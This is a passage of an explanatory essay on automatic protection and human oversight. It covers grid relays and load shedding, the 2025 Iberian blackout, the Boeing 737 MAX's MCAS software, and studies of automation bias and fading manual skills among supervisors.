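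A distance relay usually trips without deliberate delay only for faults on the nearest 80% or so of its line, because small measurement errors could otherwise make it react to a fault on the next line. It waits a few tenths of a second before tripping for faults around the far end, and often a second or more for faults beyond that. These delays let the relay nearest the fault act first, which disconnects as little equipment as possible. A more distant relay acts only if the first has failed.

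The long reach needed for backup is also risky, because a heavy load can look like a distant fault. If the current on the same line rises to 3,000 amps while the voltage sags to 200,000 volts, the relay calculates 67 ohms. A relay with a backup reach of 70 ohms would then disconnect a healthy line when the grid needs it most, as happened during the 2003 North American blackout. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) addressed this problem in a separate rule, *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard*, which defines "loadability" as relays' ability to refrain from operating under load conditions.

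When a turbine slows down, its controller admits more steam, water or gas. A common setting raises output by 100% of the machine's capacity for a 5% fall in frequency. On a 50 Hz grid, a fall of 0.1 Hz is 0.2%, so a 500 MW generator with spare capacity adds 20 MW. Generators with the same percentage setting share the increase in output in proportion to their size, without communicating. This automatic frequency response stops the fall but leaves the frequency slightly low. A slower, central controller then adjusts selected power stations over several minutes to restore it to normal.

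Continental Europe requires the full response within 30 seconds, which is fast enough for the 1% loss but far too slow for the 10% loss. Batteries can respond much sooner. According to NERC's *SOR 2025 Infographic* (2025), batteries in Texas and the western grid help keep frequency from falling as far below 60 Hz. Controllers also have to reduce output when demand suddenly falls. Data centres twice cut their demand by more than 1,000 MW in 2025, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's latest annual assessment.

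If the frequency keeps falling, relays in substations disconnect customers in stages, which is called load shedding. NERC's *Proposed Reliability Standard PRC-006-2* (2014) describes this as a way to arrest the decline, help the frequency recover and preserve the system as a last resort. In continental Europe, load shedding starts at 49 Hz with about 5% of demand. It continues in at least six steps, and by 48 Hz it should have disconnected about half of demand. In the northeastern United States, the main steps are at 59.5, 59.3, 59.1 and 58.9 Hz, each covering about 7% of demand. A slower relay disconnects a little more if the frequency stays below 59.5 Hz for ten seconds.

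Disconnecting customers in steps limits how many lose power. In the earlier example, the frequency reaches 49 Hz after 1.6 seconds with 10% of the supply missing. If the first step disconnects 5% of demand, the shortage halves and the frequency falls at about 0.31 Hz per second. It reaches 48.8 Hz about 0.6 seconds later, and a second step of 5% removes the rest of the shortage. In practice, the frequency would fall slightly further while the breakers opened. If the relays had disconnected half of all customers at once, the frequency would have risen sharply, and the generators' protection against running too fast might have disconnected them.

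Individual companies can't freely choose their thresholds, because the steps work only if all the relays follow the same plan. NERC's *PRC-006-NPCC-1 Reliability Standard* (2012), which covers the northeast, fixes the number of steps and their frequencies. A company that needs to depart from them must tell the regional planner and provide a technical study showing that the change will not significantly harm the wider grid.

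A **special protection scheme** is set up in advance to respond to a particular failure. Suppose a hydroelectric station sends 2,000 MW to a city over two lines that can carry 1,200 MW each. If one line fails, the other has to carry all 2,000 MW and may soon fail too. The scheme detects that the first line's breakers have opened and disconnects 800 MW of the station's generators. Frequency response elsewhere on the grid then replaces the missing power.

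Without the scheme, operators would have to limit the station to 1,200 MW even when both lines were working, in case one failed. Schemes like this let companies use more of their existing lines, but they depend on a detailed prediction of how the grid will behave. If someone builds another power station nearby, 800 MW may no longer be the right amount to disconnect. A false signal would disconnect 800 MW of generation unnecessarily.

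### Why relays work with local measurements and fixed actions

The grid's fastest protection can keep working when a control room can no longer monitor the grid, because most relays use measurements from their own substation. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) recorded 42 significant failures in 2024 of the computer systems that operators use to monitor and control the grid. In 27 of them, a control centre completely lost its ability to monitor or control equipment. One cause of such failures was an expired licence for a network connection. None of the 42 led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply. That may partly be because no major fault happened at the same time, but a relay that depended on the same network would have been useless during the failure.

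Relays can act independently, but they respond only to what they measure. A load-shedding relay that measures only frequency cannot account for voltage problems that disconnecting customers may cause. Bialek reports in *Iberian blackout* that during the blackout of April 2025, load shedding pushed already rising voltages even higher.

Schemes that need measurements from several places are harder to keep reliable. For instance, either separate local relays or a central controller can shed load when voltage is low. NERC's *Reliability Standards-PRC-010-1* separated the centrally controlled version from the others because of the reliability it requires. A central controller can choose a better response, but it stops working if its communication links fail, and one mistake can affect a large area.

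Fixed actions make protection easier to check. A technician can feed a relay the current and voltage of a simulated fault and see whether it trips after the right delay. Planners can simulate the combined effect of thousands of relays because each has only a few possible responses. Even so, with this many relays some settings are always wrong, and NERC has collected detailed records of the consequences.

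### How often protection gets it wrong

NERC calls an error by a protection system a misoperation. The term covers failing to operate, operating late and operating unnecessarily, according to the *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) by ReliabilityFirst, one of six regional bodies that monitor the grid for NERC.

In 2024, NERC counted 1,085 misoperations out of 19,370 operations, a rate of 5.6%. The rate was 9.5% in 2015 and 6.4% in 2020, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Report finds improved grid resilience to severe weather*. Regional figures for 2025 are similar. The North Dakota Transmission Authority's *Resilience of the Electric Grid in North Dakota* (2026), which reprints an assessment by the Midwest Reliability Organization (MRO), gives 6.3% for MRO's region. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* gives 4.3% for the western grid in the last three months of the year.

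These percentages do not mean that a relay has a one-in-eighteen chance of failing when a fault occurs, because misoperations include trips when there was no fault. The count of operations also leaves out the hours in which relays correctly did nothing, so good weather can make the rate look worse. ReliabilityFirst finds higher rates in winter and autumn, when there is less lightning and relays have fewer real faults to clear. In the northeast, the rate rose from 8.3% in 2023 to 12.3% in 2024. NERC attributes this to fewer operations as well as more misoperations, some caused by flooding and some by repeated errors on unrepaired equipment.

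Unnecessary trips are by far the most common misoperation, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS*. Roughly half happen during a fault, such as one on a neighbouring line, and the rest happen when there is no fault. Most do little damage on their own. But of the 60 transmission disturbances in 2024 that were serious enough for NERC to analyse, 34 involved a misoperation. NERC does not claim that misoperations caused all 34, and they often only made an existing problem worse.

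People cause many of these mechanical mistakes. Over the five years to 2024, ReliabilityFirst traced 39% of misoperations in its region to human errors in settings, logic, design or installation, and 44% to equipment. The rest had other or unknown causes. Technicians had left test switches open, wired equipment incorrectly and entered settings into the wrong relay. Such mistakes may stay hidden until a fault occurs. In one case in 2024, the protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault because of an error of this kind, which could have damaged the generator.

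NERC also scores misoperations by their likely effect. Its *Misoperations Impact Score* gives equipment faults a weight of 0.5, human errors 0.85 and unknown causes 1. A broken part is often an isolated problem, while errors from poor procedures or unknown causes are more likely to recur.

### Failing to trip or tripping wrongly

Engineers can reduce one kind of error fairly easily by accepting more of the other. Suppose a single relay has a 1% chance of missing a real fault and a 1% chance, over some period, of tripping without one. The table shows how combining several such relays changes these chances, assuming their errors are independent.

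| Arrangement | Misses a real fault | Trips wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | 1% | 1% |
| Two relays, either can trip | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two relays, both must agree | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Three relays, two must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

The assumption that the relays fail independently is optimistic. If an engineer calculates a setting incorrectly and technicians enter it in all three relays, all three will produce the same wrong result. Owners can reduce this risk by using relays from different manufacturers or with different measurement methods, though all three may still rely on the same model of the grid.

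On transmission lines, engineers have traditionally preferred an unnecessary trip to a missed fault. A missed fault can destroy equipment, start a fire or throw generators out of step, and backup relays then have to disconnect a larger area. A healthy line that trips by mistake can usually return to service. This preference makes less sense when the grid is already short of lines, because each unnecessary trip pushes more power onto the remaining ones. The balance also depends on the equipment. MRO warns that both kinds of error can greatly worsen an event when they involve the relays that protect a substation's main connections or those that act when a circuit breaker fails.

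### What operators still do

The grid can usually tolerate an unnecessary trip because operators keep enough spare capacity to cover it. Under the N-1 rule, they run the grid so that it can lose any single important element, such as a line, transformer or generator, without overloading the rest. If three identical lines can each carry 1,000 MW, operators limit the total to 2,000 MW. If one line then trips, even by mistake, the other two can carry the power.

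After relays deal with the first failure, the grid is safe for the moment, but it could not safely lose another line. With two lines left, operators must bring the total down to 1,000 MW to satisfy the rule again, usually by changing the output of power stations. For the most serious limits in North America, they have at most 30 minutes. Computers help by repeatedly simulating the loss of each element and listing the losses that would cause an overload.

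N-1 does not cover every combination of failures. Two lines on the same towers may fail together, and a misoperation during a storm can turn one failure into two. Planners study some of these combinations and may add a special protection scheme for the worst ones, but preparing for all of them would leave much of the grid's capacity unused.

People also choose the relays' settings and revise them as the grid changes, increasingly with the help of software. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023) describes one existing use of AI, a program that searches for better settings for relays that measure distance. An engineer can review its proposals before anyone installs them.

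Restoring supply takes much longer than disconnecting it. After a trip, someone has to check whether the equipment is damaged, whether repair crews are working on it, and whether there is enough generation to supply the reconnected customers. Some relays automatically try to reconnect a line after a second or so, because a fault caused by lightning often clears once the power is off. For longer outages, ReliabilityFirst warns that staff tend to switch equipment back on before finding out why it tripped, so the same misoperation may happen again.

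### Permission in advance to cut customers off

Power shortages often develop over minutes or hours, at first too slowly to trigger automatic load shedding, so operators may have to disconnect customers themselves. In 2012 FERC approved one standard for automatic load shedding and another for load-shedding plans (NERC, 2012). The second required operators who had run out of other remedies to shed load rather than risk an uncontrolled collapse. Under another standard of that period, NERC expected companies to state in writing that operators could shed load without approval from more senior staff.

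Operators needed this authority because the decision to shed load is unpleasant and easy to postpone. Shedding load immediately harms identifiable customers to prevent a blackout that might not have happened anyway. An operator who acts in time therefore has trouble proving that the action was necessary, and a manager asked for permission may want to wait for more information. After the 2003 blackout, American and Canadian investigators recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they shed load under approved guidelines.

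The Texas power grid came close to collapse during the winter storm of February 2021. Freezing weather shut down power stations while demand for heating was very high, and shortly before two in the morning the frequency fell to 59.302 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which automatic load shedding would have started. The frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes, and if that had lasted nine minutes, many more generators could have disconnected. The operators ordered local companies to cut off customers in several steps, totaling 10,500 MW, and the frequency recovered. They had several minutes to act, but would have lost much of that time if they had first woken an executive and explained the situation.

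The decision prevented a collapse of the whole Texas grid but left many people without heating for days in dangerous cold. Operators had planned to rotate the outages between areas. They often could not, because the shortage was so large and many of the remaining circuits served hospitals and other essential users or were reserved for automatic load shedding. Operators were able to save the grid in the first few minutes because they had the authority to act quickly, but protecting the people it served would have required decisions long before the storm, such as preparing power stations for the cold and choosing circuits that companies could safely switch off in turn.

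## What happens when automatic protection meets a failure it was not built for?

The Texas operators faced a shortage of power, the emergency that load shedding is designed for. Spain and Portugal faced a different emergency on 28 April 2025. Voltage rose too high, and power plants disconnected to protect their equipment. Load shedding then worked as designed but did not save the grid. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX also worked as designed in 2018 and 2019, when false sensor readings caused it to push the noses of two airliners down repeatedly, and both crashed.

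### Reactive power and overvoltage

Spain's main transmission lines run at about 400,000 volts, or 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage far above this level can damage equipment, so relays disconnect a power plant when the voltage near it gets too high. Unlike frequency, voltage varies from place to place, so a power plant in the north of Spain can do little to lower the voltage in the south.

Operators control voltage through reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy flows back and forth in every cycle between the generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines, motors and other equipment. Reactive power is the measure of this flow, which does no useful work. By convention, capacitors "produce" reactive power and coils of wire "absorb" it. As Bialek explains, producing more raises the voltage and absorbing more lowers it.

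A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs is proportional to the square of its current. Suppose a heavily loaded line produces 60 units and absorbs 80, so that overall it absorbs 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much, or 20 units. It now produces 40 more than it absorbs, which pushes the voltage up. A lightly loaded grid therefore tends to have high voltage.

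Conventional power stations can continuously adjust how much reactive power they absorb. Grid operators also have shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power when someone connects them. Solar and wind plants could help too, but Spanish rules made them absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to the power they generated. If such a plant absorbs 20 units at full output, it absorbs only 10 at half output, even if the voltage is too high. Portugal required its plants to respond to voltage.

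Spain's voltage limits also left little margin for error. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the final report on the blackout by an expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so some plants could begin to disconnect at a voltage the rules still allowed.

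### How calming the grid raised its voltage

Wind and solar plants were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity on the morning of 28 April, much of it in the southwest. According to Bialek, only ten conventional plants were continuously adjusting their reactive power, mostly in the centre and north. One unit in Andalusia, in the south, had become unavailable the evening before. Another replaced it overnight, but the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, decided in the morning that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), the panel's slides for an engineering workshop.

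At 12:03, power and voltage in Spain and Portugal began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and this lasted five minutes. At 12:19 a slower swing began. About once every five seconds, the Iberian grid swung in the opposite direction to the grids of eastern Europe and back. Swings like these can grow until two regions fall out of step and their connections break.

Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to stop the oscillations. They reduced exports to France, reconnected lines inside Spain and changed the setting of a direct-current link between the countries. Operators also disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was dipping during the oscillations. The oscillations stopped, but almost every step raised the voltage. With more lines connected, each carried less power. Lower exports reduced the load further, and the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed reactive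 power.

At 12:32:00 the voltage was below 420 kV and the swings had died down, so the grid looked healthy by the usual measures. But there had been warnings earlier in the day. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that high voltage had already disconnected some large customers at around 10:30. During the morning, operators made more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. In one ten-minute period they disconnected 17 shunt reactors and reconnected five lines. Control-room software typically checks the grid's safety every five to fifteen minutes, so after that many changes its latest results may be out of date.

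EPRI also reviewed recordings of calls between control rooms. The transmission operators knew that the south was short of plants that could control voltage, and they mentioned the market's ranking of plants by price as an obstacle to starting more. It is unclear from the recordings whether the operators believed they had authority to ignore that ranking. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and Endesa supplied the recordings. Both companies had an interest in drawing attention to the control room, although EPRI took its list of switching actions from the official investigation.

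### From the first large trip to the collapse

The voltage started to climb soon after 12:32:00. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Demand on local networks appeared to rise by 317 MW, partly because high voltage had switched off rooftop solar panels. The first large disconnection followed at 12:32:57.

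| Time | What happened | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, along with the wind and solar plants behind it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and load shedding started | More plants disconnected from here on |
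| 12:33:20 | The link to Morocco opened because of low frequency | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France opened | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnected and the grid collapsed | All that remained |

The three large steps total 2,010 MW. With the smaller losses and the apparent rise in demand before 12:32:57, the shortfall by 12:33:18 was more than 2,500 MW. That was still within continental Europe's fast reserve, so the shortage alone should not have caused a blackout. But when each plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the load on nearby lines fell. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect.

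Some of the plants' relays tripped too readily. According to Modern Power Systems, the voltage on the 400 kV side of the transformer near Granada was 417.9 kV when it disconnected, within even the narrower European range. The relay was measuring the other side, where the voltage was too high. The panel found that relays at some plants had thresholds below the level the rules required, and that some tripped instantly, without a delay to let a brief rise pass. In its first report, in October 2025, the panel could not explain the Badajoz trips or most of those that followed. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a slide summary of the final report, describes the whole sequence as a cascade of overvoltage disconnections.

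The events were also too fast for the official scale that European grid operators use to classify incidents. The scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above its reference level for 16 seconds, according to the part of the panel's report reprinted in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

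More than 50 million people lost power, in some areas for up to 16 hours.

### Manual reactors and automatic load shedding

At 12:32, about 58% of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected, according to ENTSO-E. The rest could have absorbed reactive power and lowered the voltage, but each reactor stayed disconnected unless an operator connected it manually. Operators had disconnected some of them only minutes earlier, when the oscillations were pulling the voltage down. After the first large trip, they had 22 seconds to notice the problem, choose reactors in the right places and connect them before Spain began to lose synchronism.

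Other countries switch such equipment automatically. EPRI reports that the French grid operator does so for about half of its devices. During a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession, which helped prevent a collapse. That fault was different from Spain's, so it does not prove that automatic reactors would have prevented the Spanish collapse. Stronger evidence comes from the panel's simulations, in which larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Adding more heavy spinning machines to slow the fall in frequency would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with their neighbours.

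Automatic switching would have needed careful design in these conditions. During the slower oscillation, the voltage rose and fell about every five seconds, and a controller with no delay might have connected and disconnected reactors with each swing. One with a ten-second delay would not have responded to the swings and would still have had some time to act after the first large trip. Local controllers could have acted earlier, as the voltage climbed in the minute before that trip.

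Load shedding, by contrast, acted on time but made the voltage problem worse. As the frequency fell, relays cut off pumps and then other customers. According to Bialek, those customers' equipment had been absorbing reactive power, and the power flowing to them had kept the lines loaded. Disconnecting them raised the voltage again, which disconnected more generators and lowered the frequency further.

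EPRI describes the same danger in general terms, and ENTSO-E lists among the causes of the collapse a further loss of reactive power absorption by both customers and generators. But load shedding did not start the cascade. The Iberian grid had already lost more than 2,500 MW of generation and was losing synchronism when the relays acted, so switching off load shedding would probably not have saved it, though the relays may have shortened the last few seconds before the collapse.

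### Recommendations and a dispute over blame

Press accounts differ on how firmly the panel recommended automatic control of reactors. Power Magazine reports that the panel recommended that grid operators introduce automatic control instead of relying on manual switching. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes a more cautious recommendation to analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. The recommendations are voluntary.

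The panel recommended that emergency defence plans include protection that detects fast changes in voltage and acts on them. It also wanted load shedding to account for local solar power. On a sunny day, a neighbourhood's solar panels may produce more than its residents use, and cutting it off then makes a power shortage worse. A relay can avoid this by checking which way the power is flowing. The panel also recommended that solar and wind plants respond to voltage wherever possible, and that grid operators check power plants' protection settings and investigate unexpected disconnections even on normal days.

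Red Eléctrica responded to the final report by saying that it "did not fail". The company said that the panel had found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout, and that Spain was already carrying out many of the recommendations. It had already made its case in *The SO presents its report* (June 2025), arguing that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have tolerated and that conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. It also said that its own reactors worked correctly, but that a reactor is either on or off and cannot replace the continuous adjustment those plants were required to provide.

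The panel's findings support much of this. Several large conventional plants met their reactive power targets less than 75% of the time, though the rules set no response time and no penalty for falling short. But the panel also listed the manual reactors, which Red Eléctrica controlled, among the causes. The panel's mandate did not include assigning liability. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies over "serious" ones.

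### What MCAS was for

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s. In some conditions, the new engines and their housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. To counter the nose-up push, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail.

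MCAS worked in the following way, according to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board:

1. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. If the reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors exceeded a threshold, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. The pilots could stop or reverse this movement with electric switches on their control wheels.
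4. If the reading was still too high five seconds after they used those switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The fourth step made a small action dangerous. Suppose MCAS moves the stabiliser by two units and the pilot moves it back by one and a half. After four rounds, the stabiliser is two units out of position, even though the pilot responded every time. A faulty sensor can keep this going until the pilots switch off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser.

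### Three flights with a false reading

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX flew in Indonesia with its left angle-of-attack sensor reading about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. After several unexpected nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser's motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he turned it off for the rest of the flight. The crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

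A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day with the same false reading. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully reverse the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the switches after two nose-down movements. But the aircraft was still out of balance, and the switches had disconnected the pilots' electric controls along with MCAS. The crew could still turn a wheel by hand to correct the balance, but AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience*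 reports that the aircraft was flying too fast for this to work, so they turned the electric controls back on, which also reconnected MCAS. It acted again five seconds after their last electric correction, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

According to Flying, Boeing left MCAS out of pilot training because it expected pilots to recognise a malfunction as a familiar problem, a stabiliser that moves without command. Pilots had a memorised procedure for that problem, which included the cutout switches. MCAS's behaviour was harder to recognise because it stopped when the pilots corrected it and started again a few seconds later.

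Boeing tested its assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. It did not simulate a failed sensor, so the test pilots did not also face the stall warning or conflicting speed and altitude readings. On this basis, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". A more severe rating would have brought stricter design requirements.

The NTSB found that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which let manufacturers assume pilots would respond promptly and correctly. Pilots on all three Lion Air and Ethiopian flights, including the one that landed safely, did not respond as assumed. The board asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could cause, and to develop better ways to test how pilots will respond. The board did not judge the crews, and one safe landing does not show that the other two crews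 could have done the same.

Boeing kept MCAS but reduced what it could do. The new software uses both sensors, as Air101 (2019) reported while the work was under way. In the version the FAA approved in November 2020, MCAS does not act if the two readings differ too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser too far for the pilots to hold the nose up with the control column. The FAA also required training on the system. With only two sensors, the computer cannot tell which one is right when they disagree, so the aircraft loses MCAS in those cases. This matters little because pilots can fly the 737 MAX without it.

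### Did one case need more automation and the other less?

heise's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* concludes that automation must replace manual interventions in the grid. MCAS seems to teach the reverse, since the pilots would have been safer if the software had left the stabiliser alone. The comparison changes once the Spanish plants' own relays are included, because they were already automatic and they drove the cascade.

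| | Overvoltage relays at Spanish plants | Load shedding | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | High voltage near the plant | Falling frequency | High angle of attack |
| Evidence required | A local reading, in some cases for only an instant | Frequency, with no check on voltage | A reading from one sensor, with no check against the other |
| Limit on the action | One plant or group of plants each, but no limit on how many disconnected together | A fixed block of customers at each step | Each movement was limited, but the number of movements was not |
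| What people could see | Grid operators could not observe most small solar plants | The whole sequence took a few seconds | The nose dropped and a wheel turned, amid several other warnings |
| Means of override | None in the time available | None in the time available | Electric switches stopped it briefly; cutout switches stopped it but also disabled the pilots' electric control |

Only the reactors clearly needed more automation. The relays at the plants needed higher thresholds and longer delays, which would have made them act less often. Load shedding needs more information before it acts, such as the voltage and the direction of power flow. Boeing similarly changed MCAS to compare more evidence and gave it less authority, but kept it automatic.

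Relays act too quickly for a person to override them, so their limits have to be set correctly beforehand. The MCAS emergencies lasted for minutes, long enough for the pilots to intervene, but to do so they needed a clear indication of the fault and a way to stop the software without losing their own controls.

Automatic reactors would need similar limits. If a controller connected several large reactors because of one false reading, it could pull down the voltage on a healthy grid, and low voltage can also cause a blackout. Comparing readings from several instruments would make this less likely, as would capping how many reactors the controller may switch before an operator checks the result. The cap would have to be high enough for an emergency like the one in Spain, where many reactors had to come on within seconds.

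## Can a person watch a machine and take over when it fails?

A controller that stops at a preset limit and leaves the rest to an operator is safe only if the operator is ready to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied industrial process plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation itself makes this less likely. She pointed out that designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. The operator then has the hardest and rarest tasks, and few chances to practise them.

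An experienced operator changes a plant's output in a few smooth steps, while a beginner overshoots and corrects repeatedly. According to Bainbridge, an operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner again. They also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. People usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than normal.

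Operators who take over also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. In manually controlled plants, they might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over suddenly hasn't had that preparation.

Watching a machine is also hard. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Bainbridge doubted the traditional remedy of making operators log the readings, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also process more information than a person can, and faster, so its supervisor can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

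Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own in the paper. Later experiments tested several parts of her argument: whether people lose track of the situation, accept wrong answers, approve actions out of habit and forget their skills.

### Losing track of the situation

A supervisor is out of the loop when they no longer know enough about what the machine is doing to take over. In a 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task using an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the expert system failed, people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide by themselves. People who had kept more control while the system was working lost less awareness. The researchers suspected that people understand a situation less well when they passively receive an answer than when they work one out.

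More automation does not always have this effect. In Mica Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task with different amounts of automation, which sometimes failed. When the computer carried out the actions, people performed best in normal conditions but recovered worse from failures. They were more aware of the situation when the computer chose between the options, perhaps because they had more attention to spare.

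Research on cars is similarly mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some earlier studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often when partial automation was on. Studies also disagree on whether such systems change drivers' mental workload. What a supervisor knows seems to depend on how much is automated, which tasks the machine takes, and what the person does with the spare time.

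### Accepting a wrong diagnosis

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) tested it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* with 56 engineering students, who supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The students trained for a day and then worked through five 40-minute blocks of six faults each. They had to find the cause of each fault and order the right repair.

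The researchers divided the students into four groups of 14. The first group worked without help. The second received a diagnosis from a computer, and the third received a diagnosis and a list of actions to take. The fourth received the same information as the third, but the computer carried out the actions once the student confirmed. Students with a computer aid had it for the middle three blocks. The researchers told them that the aid was not perfect and that they should check every diagnosis.

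Students with an aid correctly diagnosed almost 100% of ordinary faults, compared with about 91% for the group without help. But near the end of the fourth block, the computer gave its first wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid accepted it. In the group without help, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to detect the error, but they had spent less time on each one than the students who caught it. So an approval screen that forces people to open the evidence might not have prevented most of these mistakes.

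We can roughly calculate from these results when such an aid is worthwhile. With an aid, the students got about 100% of ordinary faults right, and 57% rejected the wrong diagnosis. Without one, the figures were about 91% and 93%. If accepting a wrong diagnosis is as harmful as any other mistake, the aid reduces total harm as long as it is wrong less than about 20% of the time. If it is ten times as harmful, that limit falls to about 2%. This assumes that people behave the same however often the aid fails, although they would probably check more carefully if it failed often.

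The test was also narrow, since it used student operators and only one wrong diagnosis. In earlier experiments with a similar task, between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Participants who had never seen the aid fail, for example during training, were more likely to rely on it without checking. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers did. This suggests that supervisors should see the machine fail in training, where the mistakes are harmless.

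### Approval that becomes a habit

A person who has approved many correct actions may start to approve them without checking them. The life-support experiment offers some evidence of this. All three groups with an aid checked fewer of the useful but optional readings as the experiment went on, though they still checked about 94% of the necessary ones. The students who only had to confirm the computer's plan spent less time checking than those who received only a diagnosis. For the most complicated faults, they often skipped the tests needed to rule out another cause.

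These changes appeared within two hours of work with the aid, while a real supervisor may approve actions for years. Hospital software provides evidence from longer use. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts they saw when prescribing. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so the doctors were often right to override them, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day can easily dismiss an important one too.

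Programmers who use AI agents also seem to stop approving each action. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. So at least some of them had moved from being in the loop, where they approved each action, to being on the loop, where they watched and stepped in when needed. The figures do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments, and most programming does not require a response within seconds.

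Letting people veto an action might keep them more alert than asking them to approve it. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar simulation, where one version of the aid acted by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within a fixed time. Its users spent longer checking the diagnosis than people who received only recommendations, and they performed better after the aid failed completely. But the groups worked under different time pressure, so the veto may not have caused the difference.

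### Which skills fade

Some skills fade more than others when people stop using them. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft. They flew with different combinations of automation, while a copilot working for the researchers carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

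The 16 pilots could still fly by hand fairly well. On the way to the airport, they strayed more than 10 knots from their assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot and 23% by hand, but with so few pilots this difference may be due to chance. They did much worse at keeping track of the flight without the navigation computer, and only one avoided a significant error. Three descended below the permitted minimum height, and seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing. All had learned this older method in their first training, but none had practised it recently.

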